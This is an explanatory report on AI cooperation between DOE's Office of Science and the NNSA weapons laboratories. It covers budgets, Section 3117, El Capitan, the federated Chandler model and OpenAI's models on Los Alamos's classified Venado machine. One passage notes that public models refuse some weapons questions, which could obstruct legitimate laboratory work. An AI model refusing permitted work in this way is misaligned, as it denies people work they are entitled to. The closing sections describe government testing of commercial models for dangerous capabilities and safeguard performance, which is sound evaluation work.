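# How the Department of Energy's Office of Science and its nuclear weapons laboratories work together on AI

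## Two branches of one department: missions, money and legal limits

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds much of the country's research in physics, chemistry and computing, and also designs and builds its nuclear warheads. This combination dates back to the Manhattan Project, whose laboratories passed to the Atomic Energy Commission and eventually, in 1977, to the new DOE. Both sides of the department now develop artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Science funds basic research, and its researchers publish most of what they find. It also runs civilian supercomputers, including those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear warheads, nonproliferation (stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and the materials for them) and the Navy's reactors, and it keeps much of its work secret. How far the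 two can work together on AI depends a good deal on lines of command and budgets. Since December 2025, it has also depended on a law that restricts what NNSA may spend its AI money on.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) describes NNSA as a "semiautonomous" agency within DOE. Congress set it up in 2000, after an espionage scare at Los Alamos. Under the founding act, NNSA staff answer to the Secretary of Energy only through NNSA's own administrator, currently Brandon Williams, and no other DOE official may give them orders. The Office of Science has no such legal separation. Its director answers to the Under Secretary for Science, who also oversees the Office of Technology Commercialization, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget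 Request*. The Under Secretary can therefore direct the Office of Science but not Los Alamos, and the two lines of command meet only at the top of the department.

DOE has 17 national laboratories. The Office of Science oversees ten: Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC and Thomas Jefferson. NNSA oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also called the tri-labs. The other four belong to DOE's energy and clean-up offices. Contractors run every laboratory except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, where federal employees do the work. Typically, a university, company or partnership wins a contract to manage a government-owned site and employs the scientists there. The University of Tennessee and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, manage Oak Ridge together. A partnership of Battelle, the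 University of California and the Texas A&M University System took over Los Alamos in 2018. A consortium that includes the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel took over Livermore in 2007, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over Sandia in 2017.

A laboratory can take paid work from offices other than the one that oversees it, so the two branches are less separate than an organisation chart suggests. Oak Ridge does work for NNSA, and scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore receive Office of Science money for unclassified research.

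Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosive part of warheads, and each reviews the other's work. Los Alamos is designing the W93, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and also makes plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. Livermore is responsible for the W87-1, for the Air Force's new intercontinental missile, and the W80-4, for a new cruise missile. It also operates the National Ignition Facility, a very large laser that compresses small fuel capsules until they undergo fusion. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers most of the rest of a weapon, including the electronics that arm and fire it and the safeguards against accident or unauthorised use.

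### What each branch wants AI for

The two branches have separate programmes for large-scale computing with similar names. The Office of Science's Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) programme pays for open scientific computing. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) programme pays for weapons simulation and the supercomputers that run it. ASC exists because the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Since then, NNSA has relied on simulation and experiment to keep warheads safe and reliable, an approach called stockpile stewardship.

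The Office of Science mostly wants AI to speed up discovery and run complicated instruments. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget document that gathers AI spending from across the department, lists AI for generating hypotheses, controlling experiments in real time and tuning particle accelerators. High-energy physicists plan to prepare exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) for training models. Fusion researchers want faster simulations of unstable plasma and AI agents to help operate their machines. Biologists want automated laboratories in which a model analyses each result as it arrives. ASCR pays for the underlying mathematics and computer science, including methods to check whether a model's output is correct.

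NNSA has nearly the opposite problem with data. Its specialists can draw on only a limited number of past underground tests and relatively few full-scale experiments, and a mistake could have very serious consequences. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), written by staff from all three NNSA laboratories and NNSA itself, sets out how ASC meant to deal with this. It proposes filling gaps in the experimental record with simulated data and building known physical laws into the models, so that a model trained on few examples would still produce results consistent with those laws.

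They saw uses at every stage of a warhead's life, from finding new materials to diagnosing defects in old components. The clearest case is the surrogate model, a neural network that engineers train on the results of many full physics simulations and then use to estimate the answer for new inputs. Ahrens and colleagues put the gain at up to a thousandfold, with only limited loss of accuracy. Even a much smaller gain would let a designer examine far more options than direct simulation allows.

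The 2023 strategy called for high-consequence decisions to rest on validated solutions or keep a human in the loop until researchers could better explain and validate AI predictions. It also predicted that secrecy would limit the use of "entirely open or commercial solutions", though it proposed borrowing from industry where possible. Los Alamos has since put OpenAI's models on Venado, one of its classified computers.

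NNSA's current AI programme is AI for Nuclear Security (AI4NS), a set of pilot projects for its own missions. The Department of Energy requested money for a second year of pilots in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, and expected several tools to go into early production use. Separately, NNSA's nonproliferation office trains models to detect foreign weapons programmes and assesses how AI could help an adversary build nuclear weapons.

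Little public information is available on AI4NS, and it is often limited to project titles. *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence*, in Sandia Lab News, lists five projects that Sandia leads and four in which it is a partner. They range from AI agents for 3D-printed parts to models of explosives and polymers. The article describes only one project in detail, in which three engineers, each with less than five years at Sandia, are applying AI to the "digital thread". This is a linked set of data that follows a part from its first requirements through production and testing, so that designers and factories work from the same information.

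The project has four tasks. An AI assistant will check the digital model that defines a part and correct errors such as missing parameters, which now get through quality review and delay production. Another tool will flag sensitive information in these files, which will still go to the classification office for the normal review before they go to a vendor. The other two tasks are in systems engineering, where AI will turn written documents into elements of a system model, and will search and check engineers' existing models. Sandia may be able to describe this work openly because none of it is weapons physics.

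Sandia's partners are Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and the Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA factory for non-nuclear parts. Because Oak Ridge is an Office of Science laboratory, the NNSA-funded project is a small, documented case of the two branches working together on AI. Max Anderton, one of the engineers, told Sandia Lab News that the tools would also help projects outside nuclear deterrence.

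### The money

The table shows the AI spending the Department of Energy reports for each branch, with that branch's share of the department's stated total in brackets.

| | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | $274.0m (35.6%) | $372.7m (41.9%) | $370.4m (18.8%) |
| NNSA | $175.6m (22.8%) | $282.6m (31.8%) | $224.7m (11.4%) |
| Proposed Office of AI and Quantum | none | none | $1,200.0m (60.9%) |
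| Other DOE offices | $319.4m (41.5%) | $233.6m (26.3%) | $174.0m (8.8%) |
| Stated total | $769.0m | $888.9m | $1,969.0m |

The shares are not directly comparable across years because the totals do not always cover the same offices. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which backs high-risk energy technology, accounts for $117.5m in FY2025 but is listed as "TBD" for FY2026 and FY2027, so those years' totals leave it out. If ARPA-E were also left out of FY2025, the Office of Science's share that year would be 42.1%, almost exactly what it was in FY2026, so its apparent jump is an accounting effect. NNSA's share did rise on the same basis, from 27.0% to 31.8%.

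Congress gave NNSA 61% more for AI in FY2026 than in FY2025, and the administration then proposed a cut of about 20%. The entire cut would fall on Weapons Activities, the account that pays for warheads, where AI funding would drop from $219.8m to $161.6m. The same request would raise Weapons Activities as a whole by 35%, to $27.4bn. AI would thus make up about 0.6% of the warhead account, compared with about 5% of the Office of Science's requested budget. These figures use DOE's own classifications, which mix research with purchases of commercial AI tools. The table has a single line for AI in Weapons Activities, so it doesn't show how much goes to AI4NS.

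Congress had already provided money outside the annual budget through the reconciliation law of July 2025, a large tax and spending act. The law gave DOE $150m to work towards "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. Most of that effort consists of the national laboratories and industry cleaning and preparing scientific data together, according to Zhang (2025) in *Tax and Spending Megabill Boosts Private R&D, Defense, NASA*. Researchers would then use the models through a shared cloud service. The same law gave NNSA $115m for "accelerating nuclear national security missions through artificial intelligence", as quoted in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. NNSA may commit this money until the end of September 2029. The sum is nearly as large as Weapons Activities' total AI spending in FY2025, and the law gives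 no further detail on its use.

The largest figure in the table, $1.2bn, is for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which is part of neither branch. The office sits beside the Office of Science under the Under Secretary for Science and would oversee the Genesis Mission, the DOE-led national programme of AI for science and security. The $1.2bn is about twice the AI money requested for the Office of Science and NNSA together. According to *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it would support seven new supercomputers at the national laboratories. The administration proposed to reuse unspent funds from the 2021 infrastructure law rather than request new money. FAS traced those funds to a programme of hydrogen hubs, and Congress would have to agree to the change.

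The House has not agreed so far. Its Appropriations Committee approved a bill by 34 votes to 25 on 20 May 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee left out the $1.2bn and did not mention the new office in its report (Congressional Research Service, *Energy and Water Development*, 2026). It did express support for the Genesis Mission and asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure (Villafranca, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, American Geophysical Union, 2026). It also told NNSA, when looking for partners in the mission, to build on the two branches' earlier joint effort to develop exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second.

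The House Appropriations Committee seems to prefer funding AI through existing offices. It proposed $8.525bn for the Office of Science, against a request of $7.139bn, and said this included more support for AI and high-performance computing. ASCR would get $1.175bn, $59m more than in FY2026, although the administration had requested a small cut. The committee proposed $27.07bn for NNSA, about 17% below the request but more than NNSA received in FY2026.

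None of these figures is final. The House Rules Committee cleared the bill for floor debate on 23 June, according to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 9022* (2026). The leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee first released a stopgap, around the start of August, according to Picon's *Senate releases stopgap with disaster, environment funds* (2026). The committee did not publish its own full-year energy and water bill until 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Stopgap funding runs until 11 December, and *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes negotiations as still under way. A stopgap normally continues the previous year's spending and bars new programmes, so the new office has probably received none of its $1.2bn.

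### Section 3117: what NNSA may spend AI money on

Congress sets limits on NNSA's work through a separate yearly law, the National Defense Authorization Act. Section 3117 of the act for FY2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, is titled "Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the National Nuclear Security Administration". It is now section 6340 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, 2025). Its exact wording matters for relations between the branches.

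Subsection (a) restricts how NNSA may use money it receives in FY2026 or any later year for AI research and development, for programmes that develop or manage AI applications, or for "any associated computing hardware or supporting infrastructure". Such money "may only be used to support the nuclear security missions of the Administration". The section does not define those missions. Based on the Congressional Research Service's description of NNSA's work, they would include nonproliferation, emergency response and naval reactors as well as warheads. The hardware clause is harder to interpret. If NNSA bought a computer for weapons simulation and also uses it to train AI models, as it might with El Capitan at Livermore, the computer may or may not count as associated hardware.

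The $115m from the reconciliation law probably falls outside the limit, since Congress appropriated it for FY2025. This makes little practical difference, because that law already reserves the money for nuclear security.

Subsection (b) sets out how to interpret the limit. Under its first paragraph, the limit does not prohibit an "enduring national security artificial intelligence research and development program" elsewhere in DOE or in another federal agency. The Office of Science or the proposed Office of AI and Quantum could therefore host one. The paragraph does not create or fund such a programme.

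Under the second paragraph, the limit does not bar NNSA's laboratories and factories from helping a programme of that kind if two conditions are met. The help must be provided on a full cost recovery basis, including infrastructure and utilities, "to an entity that is not a component of the Department of Energy", and it must not interfere with the site's nuclear security mission. If the Defense Department wanted Los Alamos to work on its AI programme, for instance, it would have to pay the full cost, and the project could not interfere with the laboratory's warhead work.

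Section 3117 does not explain why Congress wanted this. Senate Report 119-39, the Senate Armed Services Committee's report on its version of the bill, is the natural place to look for an explanation. The section's wording suggests Congress worried that a general national security AI programme might become established within NNSA and draw on the warhead budget, but this is an inference. DOE had already launched an initiative in 2024 that combined AI for science with AI for national security, as Zhang noted, so the idea of a broad programme was not new.

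It is unclear how NNSA may help the Office of Science. The first paragraph of subsection (b) leaves room for a national security AI programme in the Office of Science, but the second protects only help to bodies outside DOE. The plain-language summary in PolicyRisk's *Appropriate Scoping of Artificial Intelligence Research Within the Administration* follows this narrow reading, as does the summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, which still awaits review by a second editor. Taken literally, the subsection oddly gives the Pentagon a clearer right to buy AI help from Livermore than the Office of Science has. On a more generous reading, Congress applied the cost rule only to outsiders and left dealings within DOE to the department's ordinary arrangements. The word "and" between the two conditions counts against that reading, since it seems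 to require both every time.

Even on the narrow reading, the section does not forbid NNSA from helping the Office of Science. Such help lacks the special protection of subsection (b), so whether it is allowed depends on the basic limit, which concerns money made available for NNSA. If the Office of Science pays Livermore's staff from its own budget, that limit does not obviously apply. A joint project that NNSA funds should also be allowed when it serves a nuclear security mission, even if open science benefits too, because the money must "support" those missions but the section does not include the word "solely". Oak Ridge's part in the Sandia project easily meets that condition. The hard case is free help, such as NNSA lending Office of Science researchers time on an AI computer it bought after the law took effect, for work with no nuclear security purpose.

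## El Capitan and the computers the laboratories share

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built each branch's largest supercomputer with processors from AMD. El Capitan, at Livermore, belongs to NNSA and runs classified weapons simulations. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, belongs to the Office of Science, and researchers from universities and companies can apply for time on it.

Both grew out of the Exascale Computing Project, which the Office of Science and NNSA ran together from 2016 to 2024. The project paid for scientific applications, common software and early hardware research at suppliers. The laboratories bought the computers under separate contracts, although Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore had asked for bids jointly in 2018. *The Road to El Capitan*, a Livermore booklet by Auten and Epperly, says that close coordination between the project, ASCR and ASC helped NNSA run its security applications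 on software already prepared for exascale machines.

### The machine

El Capitan and Frontier differ mainly in their chips. Frontier's central processors and its accelerators, which do many simple calculations at once, have separate memories, and programs lose time copying data between them. El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A, which puts both kinds of processor in one package with a shared pool of memory. It has 11,136 nodes with four of these chips each, or 44,544 in all, according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, 2025). In *Scaling El Capitan*, a talk for a training course at Argonne, Hill (2025) said that the needs of NNSA's physics codes had influenced the chip's design. Hill leads the group of laboratory, HPE and AMD staff who prepare those codes for the machine.

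El Capitan runs an operating system that Livermore maintains for all three NNSA laboratories, while Frontier uses HPE's. Above the operating system, the two branches can use the same tools. Livermore's RAJA and Sandia's Kokkos are open-source libraries that let a programmer write a calculation once and run it on chips from different makers. Moving four Livermore codes to El Capitan's early test hardware took 12 to 41 times less staff time than moving them to its predecessor, Sierra, and Hill credited RAJA with the saving.

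El Capitan cost about $600m, draws about 30 megawatts and has a theoretical peak of 2.79 exaflops, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer*. Its measured speed was lower, at 1.742 exaflops, in November 2024, when it took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. A year later, it reached 1.809 exaflops, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). The later run used about 3% more processor cores, so most of the gain probably came from extra hardware.

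El Capitan no longer leads the TOP500 ranking. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. It stayed first in the November list, followed by El Capitan, Frontier and Argonne's Aurora, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (蔺, 2026).

### Why the ranking says little about AI

The TOP500 test, High Performance Linpack, measures how fast a computer solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Physics simulations often need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. Neural networks need much less, so developers usually train them with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. These take up less memory, and modern accelerators have special circuits that multiply them far faster. A machine's Linpack score is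 therefore a poor measure of how fast it can train a model.

A companion test, HPL-MxP, does most of the same calculation at lower precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. The computers rank quite differently on this test, according to the scores in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

| Computer | Owner | 64-bit test (exaflops) | Mixed-precision test (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Shenzhen supercomputing centre | 2.198 | 7.9 |
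| El Capitan | NNSA | 1.809 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | Office of Science | 1.353 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | Office of Science | 1.012 | 11.6 |

El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine on the mixed-precision test. LineShine has no accelerators for low-precision work, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), so lower precision speeds it up much less. El Capitan is DOE's fastest machine on both tests, but Frontier and Aurora together give the Office of Science more capacity than El Capitan gives NNSA.

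A high place in the TOP500 is weak evidence that a laboratory leads in AI. Even the mixed-precision test is only a rough guide, because it consists of solving equations, while training speed also depends on memory, networks and software. Companies also enter few of their AI machines for the ranking. Five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

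### The classified and open sides

El Capitan started out on an unclassified network, where Livermore admitted its first users in 2024. Livermore accepted the finished machine that October and moved it to a classified network in March 2025 (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025, *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*). Its users are now scientists from the three NNSA laboratories. ASC's leaders have agreed on a new procedure, with less paperwork, for dividing computing time among them.

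Tuolumne uses the same type of chip as El Capitan but is about a tenth of the size, with a peak of 0.288 exaflops. Livermore runs it as an unclassified system for open science. Outside partners can take part in projects on it, but they get access through Livermore, whereas researchers apply for Frontier through Office of Science competitions.

The two sides share code more easily than data. A programmer can write and test a program on Tuolumne with unclassified inputs, then copy it to El Capitan and run it with classified ones. The results must stay on the classified side unless reviewers clear them for release. Classification also limits what a supplier can see when something goes wrong. LLNL's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024) describes one workaround. Livermore staff wrote small programs that reproduced faults in AMD's Fortran compiler and sent them to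 AMD, which fixed the faults in later releases without needing the weapons codes.

### AI work on the machines

When Livermore unveiled El Capitan in November 2024, it said the machine would support AI for finding materials and optimising designs, as well as "intelligent AI assistants trained on classified data". Published results cover only some of these uses, and one of the best-documented results is unrelated to weapons.

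ElMerFold is a system for running protein-folding models, which predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Livermore staff and AMD engineers used it to make training data for OpenFold3, an open-source alternative to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. The main public archive of measured protein shapes supplied only about 200,000 examples, so the team used an older model, OpenFold2, to predict the shapes of about 41 million more proteins for OpenFold3 to learn from. This technique, called distillation, can take more computing than the training itself. The team originally estimated that the predictions would take more than a week on all of El Capitan.

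They then rewrote how the software used memory and kept the model loaded between predictions. With these and other changes, LLNL reports, El Capitan's chips produced structures 17 times faster than with the original software. The run sustained 2,400 structures per second, according to laboratory officials quoted in Pleasanton Weekly's *What's cooking at the Livermore lab* (2025). At that rate, 41 million structures would take just under five hours. These figures don't measure how much the extra examples improve OpenFold3.

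LLNL's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025) notes that the protein-folding run took place before El Capitan moved to national security work. A repeat would have to use Tuolumne or another open machine, and might take about two days on Tuolumne, judging by that machine's size. NNSA also gained from lending El Capitan to open science. The heavy load exposed hardware bottlenecks and faults in a new type of storage, and Livermore and AMD are adding the memory improvements to El Capitan's general software.

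The work closest to the promised classified assistant is Chandler, a language model named after a city in Arizona roughly midway between the three NNSA laboratories. Sandia leads the project and ASC pays for it, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). The aim, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, is to speed up warhead modernisation, which takes more than a decade.

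The three laboratories cannot easily pool their documents, so they use federated training. A central server sends a copy of the model to each laboratory. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents, which stay on site, and returns the adjusted weights (the numbers that a model learns). The server combines the three sets of weights into one model, and the cycle starts again.

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tested this. The team continued training Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on openly available research papers that appeared after Llama's training data ended. They split the papers evenly among the laboratories. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 32, on both Nvidia's H100 chips and the MI300A. Thirty-two nodes is only about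 0.3% of El Capitan's total.

The team then installed the system on classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained models on the laboratories' own data. Kotevska and colleagues call this data "proprietary", but they also say that part of the work is classified and that nobody outside NNSA can reproduce it. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) put its initial share of the data at about 150 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read, compared with about 2 billion for the open papers.

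No published score shows whether the finished model helps weapons engineers more than plain Llama would. Security is also a concern, because someone who obtains a model's weights may be able to recover parts of its training data. The laboratories review what they release, but Kotevska and colleagues say nobody has yet validated a way to measure such leaks on deployed systems of this size.

The same paper describes a parallel effort by the Office of Science. Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model across four of the office's open machines: Aurora and Polaris at Argonne, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Perlmutter at Berkeley. They reserved 64 nodes at each site, more than 1,700 accelerators in total, and gave each site a different kind of chemistry problem. Over eight rounds, the shared model's error measure on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it beat every model trained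 at a single site. This is better evidence than NNSA has published for its own version, because it tests what the model learned and uses a public dataset.

Staff from Sandia, Oak Ridge and Argonne wrote the paper together but describe the two efforts as independent. The NNSA team tried APPFL, the software behind the Office of Science run, along with two other packages. Both groups had similar problems. Copies of the largest models strained the memory of the shared computers that coordinated the work, and one slow site could hold up all the others. The branches compare methods and lessons here, but each trains its own models on its own machines.

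#### Simulation, design and lasers

Much of the other AI work at Livermore relies on simulations for training examples, and El Capitan makes these easier to produce. In 2018, a fluid-mixing simulation with 97.5 billion cells was the largest that Sierra could run. El Capitan runs it about twice as fast on 2,048 nodes, half as many as Sierra needed, and could run five such simulations at once.

Calculating properties such as how very hot material absorbs and emits radiation is a slow step in Hydra, Livermore's code for fusion experiments. Hermit, a surrogate model, estimates these properties instead. By August 2024, the team had run Hydra with Hermit on El Capitan's early test hardware and built a procedure to retrain Hermit when a simulation reached conditions outside its training data. The team planned to compare Hermit's speed and accuracy with those of the full physics calculation in fiscal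 year 2025.

In July 2025, Hill presented Hermit as part of ICECap, a project to find designs for fusion capsules that ignite reliably even when the capsules are slightly imperfect. Hydra, with Hermit inside it, tests candidate designs. MARBL, a newer Livermore code, then simulates many small variations of each capsule to measure how much its energy output changes. A machine-learning algorithm uses these results to pick the next batch of designs. The goal is to automate millions of simulations. Hill gave no performance figures for a design found this way, so it is hard to judge how well ICECap works.

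AI control of laser experiments is at an earlier stage, at least in public. *A National Security AI Platform*, a 2025 slide deck by Bremer, a manager at Livermore, lists "self-driving laser labs" that would run at one cycle per second, but gives no results. Bremer proposed using both the $115m for NNSA and the $150m for science from the 2025 reconciliation law to start one wider AI platform. He also warned that language models would not meet many of the main needs in simulation.

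### Testbeds

Laboratories can try a small version of an unfamiliar type of computer, called a testbed, before they buy one at full scale. Sandia does much of this testing for the three NNSA laboratories through the Vanguard programme. The current round, Vanguard-II, uses NextSilicon chips, which rearrange their internal connections to suit the program they are running. Most of NNSA's newer codes depend on Kokkos, so they cannot make good use of a chip until Kokkos runs on it. According to the ASC plan, Sandia's Kokkos team agreed a work plan with NextSilicon in fiscal year 2024 and gave the company feedback on its software through the year.

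Sandia has also tested hardware made specifically for AI. It reports that in December 2024, its staff and Cerebras, a company that makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, demonstrated training a trillion-parameter model on a single Cerebras system. The demonstration mainly tested how large a model the hardware could hold.

The Office of Science has its own AI Testbed at Argonne, in the same computing centre as Aurora. It opened to outside researchers in 2022 and has offered accelerators from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. Researchers apply with a project they intend to publish. Staff from NNSA laboratories can also apply, but they cannot bring classified codes or data.

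ASC pays for Vanguard, and the Office of Science pays for Argonne's testbed. No clear public evidence shows that the branches jointly fund either one. They buy from some of the same suppliers, including Cerebras, so NNSA can use Argonne's published results when it considers a purchase. Argonne can learn less in return, because Sandia may not be able to publish how a chip performs on weapons codes.

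## OpenAI's models at Los Alamos and the testing of AI for nuclear risk

Secrecy limits what suppliers can learn from the NNSA laboratories, but AI companies still work closely with them. Los Alamos runs models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on Venado, a classified supercomputer. NNSA and its laboratories also test commercial models for dangerous capabilities, so they both use and evaluate models from the same few companies.

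### From open science to a classified network

Los Alamos installed Venado, a supercomputer built by HPE, in 2024. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which pairs a central processor with an accelerator suited to AI, and 920 Nvidia chips that have only central processors. In its first year, researchers used it for open science, including work on new materials, DNA and disease treatment, and the resilience of the power grid.

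On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on Venado. OpenAI trained these models to work through a problem in steps before answering. The laboratory planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with researchers at Livermore and Sandia. Microsoft would help deploy the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. Los Alamos did not mention Microsoft in January or when the models went live, so the company's exact role is unclear.

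In mid-2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos had already announced a study of the risks of using generative AI in a working laboratory. They had also assessed the reasoning of o1, an earlier model in the series.

Venado moved to the classified network during the first eight months of 2025. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. NNSA (2025) published almost the same text, with "o-series" in place of "o3".

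### A company's model inside a closed network

Most of OpenAI's customers use its models over the internet, on computers that OpenAI controls or rents. The company keeps the model weights, can replace a model whenever it likes, and can check the traffic for misuse.

This arrangement can't work on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. A copy of the weights must be stored on computers inside the network, and Los Alamos said it planned to install the models on Venado. OpenAI may have encrypted the weights so that laboratory staff can run the models but not copy them. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has published how it protects the weights.

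Updates also arrive more slowly, because someone has to bring each new version in through a controlled transfer, and security staff would normally inspect it first. The laboratory may therefore run an older model than the public can use. However, the model does not change without warning, which helps scientists who need to repeat an analysis.

OpenAI staff in the company's own offices should not be able to see users' questions or the models' answers. Staff with security clearances could see some of them if they maintained the system on site, but the announcements don't cover this. Los Alamos would have to monitor for misuse, which OpenAI does elsewhere.

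The price, the contract terms and any limits on use are not public. It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed how the model responds to questions about weapons. Its public models refuse to answer some of these questions, which could obstruct legitimate work at a weapons laboratory. It is not known whether Los Alamos has trained the model further on classified documents. If it has, the model's weights may now contain secrets, as Chandler's may, and the laboratory could not simply return them to OpenAI.

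OpenAI has disclosed more about a separate agreement it reached with the Pentagon around the end of February 2026. In a statement quoted in mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won't let them use*, OpenAI said that it retained "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the checks and filters around its models, and that it would deploy the models through the cloud, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. The terms for Venado may be quite different, because the models there run on a government computer.

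### Uses, results and other suppliers

Los Alamos named two uses for Venado on the classified network, studying how plutonium ages and ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats. Plutonium changes slowly as it decays, and NNSA needs to know how long the plutonium pits in existing warheads will remain reliable. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it gave the broader aim of "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game*.

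No results from OpenAI's models on the classified machine appear to be public. The scientific advances Los Alamos credited to Venado came from its first year, before o3 arrived. The laboratory also said that staff across the national laboratories used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications". It had said the same in January 2025, so that figure does not measure the value of the Venado installation.

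It is also unclear which models run at Los Alamos now. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published in December alongside news of a wider memorandum with DOE, mentions only "advanced reasoning models". OpenAI has since released much newer models, and Los Alamos may have replaced o3 without announcing it.

The best-documented arrangement with another company is at Livermore, which has made Anthropic's Claude available across the laboratory. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* describes this as one of the largest deployments of its business product in DOE's laboratories. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was also in use or on trial at Lawrence Berkeley, an Office of Science laboratory. Both the weapons and science branches were therefore buying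 from Anthropic, although neither deployment is known to resemble the one on Venado.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon put these arrangements in doubt in February 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to use weapons without human involvement, while the Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, DOE was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its products. The outcome for Livermore is unclear.

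A later dispute showed how quickly customers can lose access to a model they do not host. In June 2026, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A copy installed inside a laboratory could keep running through such a dispute, if the contract allowed it. This may be a strong reason for NNSA, which plans warhead work over decades, to prefer installing models at its laboratories, as Los Alamos did on Venado.

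### The cost to open science

Moving Venado took an AI machine away from open research. Los Alamos says it had always planned the move, and El Capitan was also available for open research for a limited period. Outside researchers cannot count on such periods for long projects. Los Alamos has not published how much computing time open projects lost.

In August 2025, the laboratory said it planned a replacement, a "next-generation deployment in 2026" of another AI machine that would be "dedicated to basic scientific research".

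In July 2026, NNSA (2026) set out plans for two Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision. HPE will build both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and Los Alamos expected a first server for testing that summer. NNSA expected full deployment "in 2027 and 2028" but did not give a separate date for each machine.

Vision may be the promised research machine, since the name Mission suggests weapons work, but NNSA did not assign either machine to basic research in its announcement. If Vision is the replacement, open researchers will have waited at least about two years, and possibly three, after losing Venado. NNSA's dates are for full deployment, so Los Alamos could still have partly met its original date by starting a smaller system in 2026, though a single test server would not replace Venado.

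### Testing commercial models

AI companies can test their own models on most subjects, but not on nuclear weapons. If a model described a weapon design, employees without security clearances could not tell whether it would work, and the government could not legally explain it to them. NNSA's specialists can judge the answer, though they may not be able to tell the company exactly what was wrong with it.

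Biology presents a different problem because much of the relevant knowledge is public. A model can do well on written questions without being much help in a laboratory. Los Alamos and OpenAI therefore developed evaluations of how scientists can safely use multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text, in the laboratory. OpenAI said these would give a more realistic measure than text-only evaluations of how models affect outcomes in high-risk fields. Its December 2025 account includes no scores, so readers cannot tell from it how much the models helped or whether their safeguards worked.

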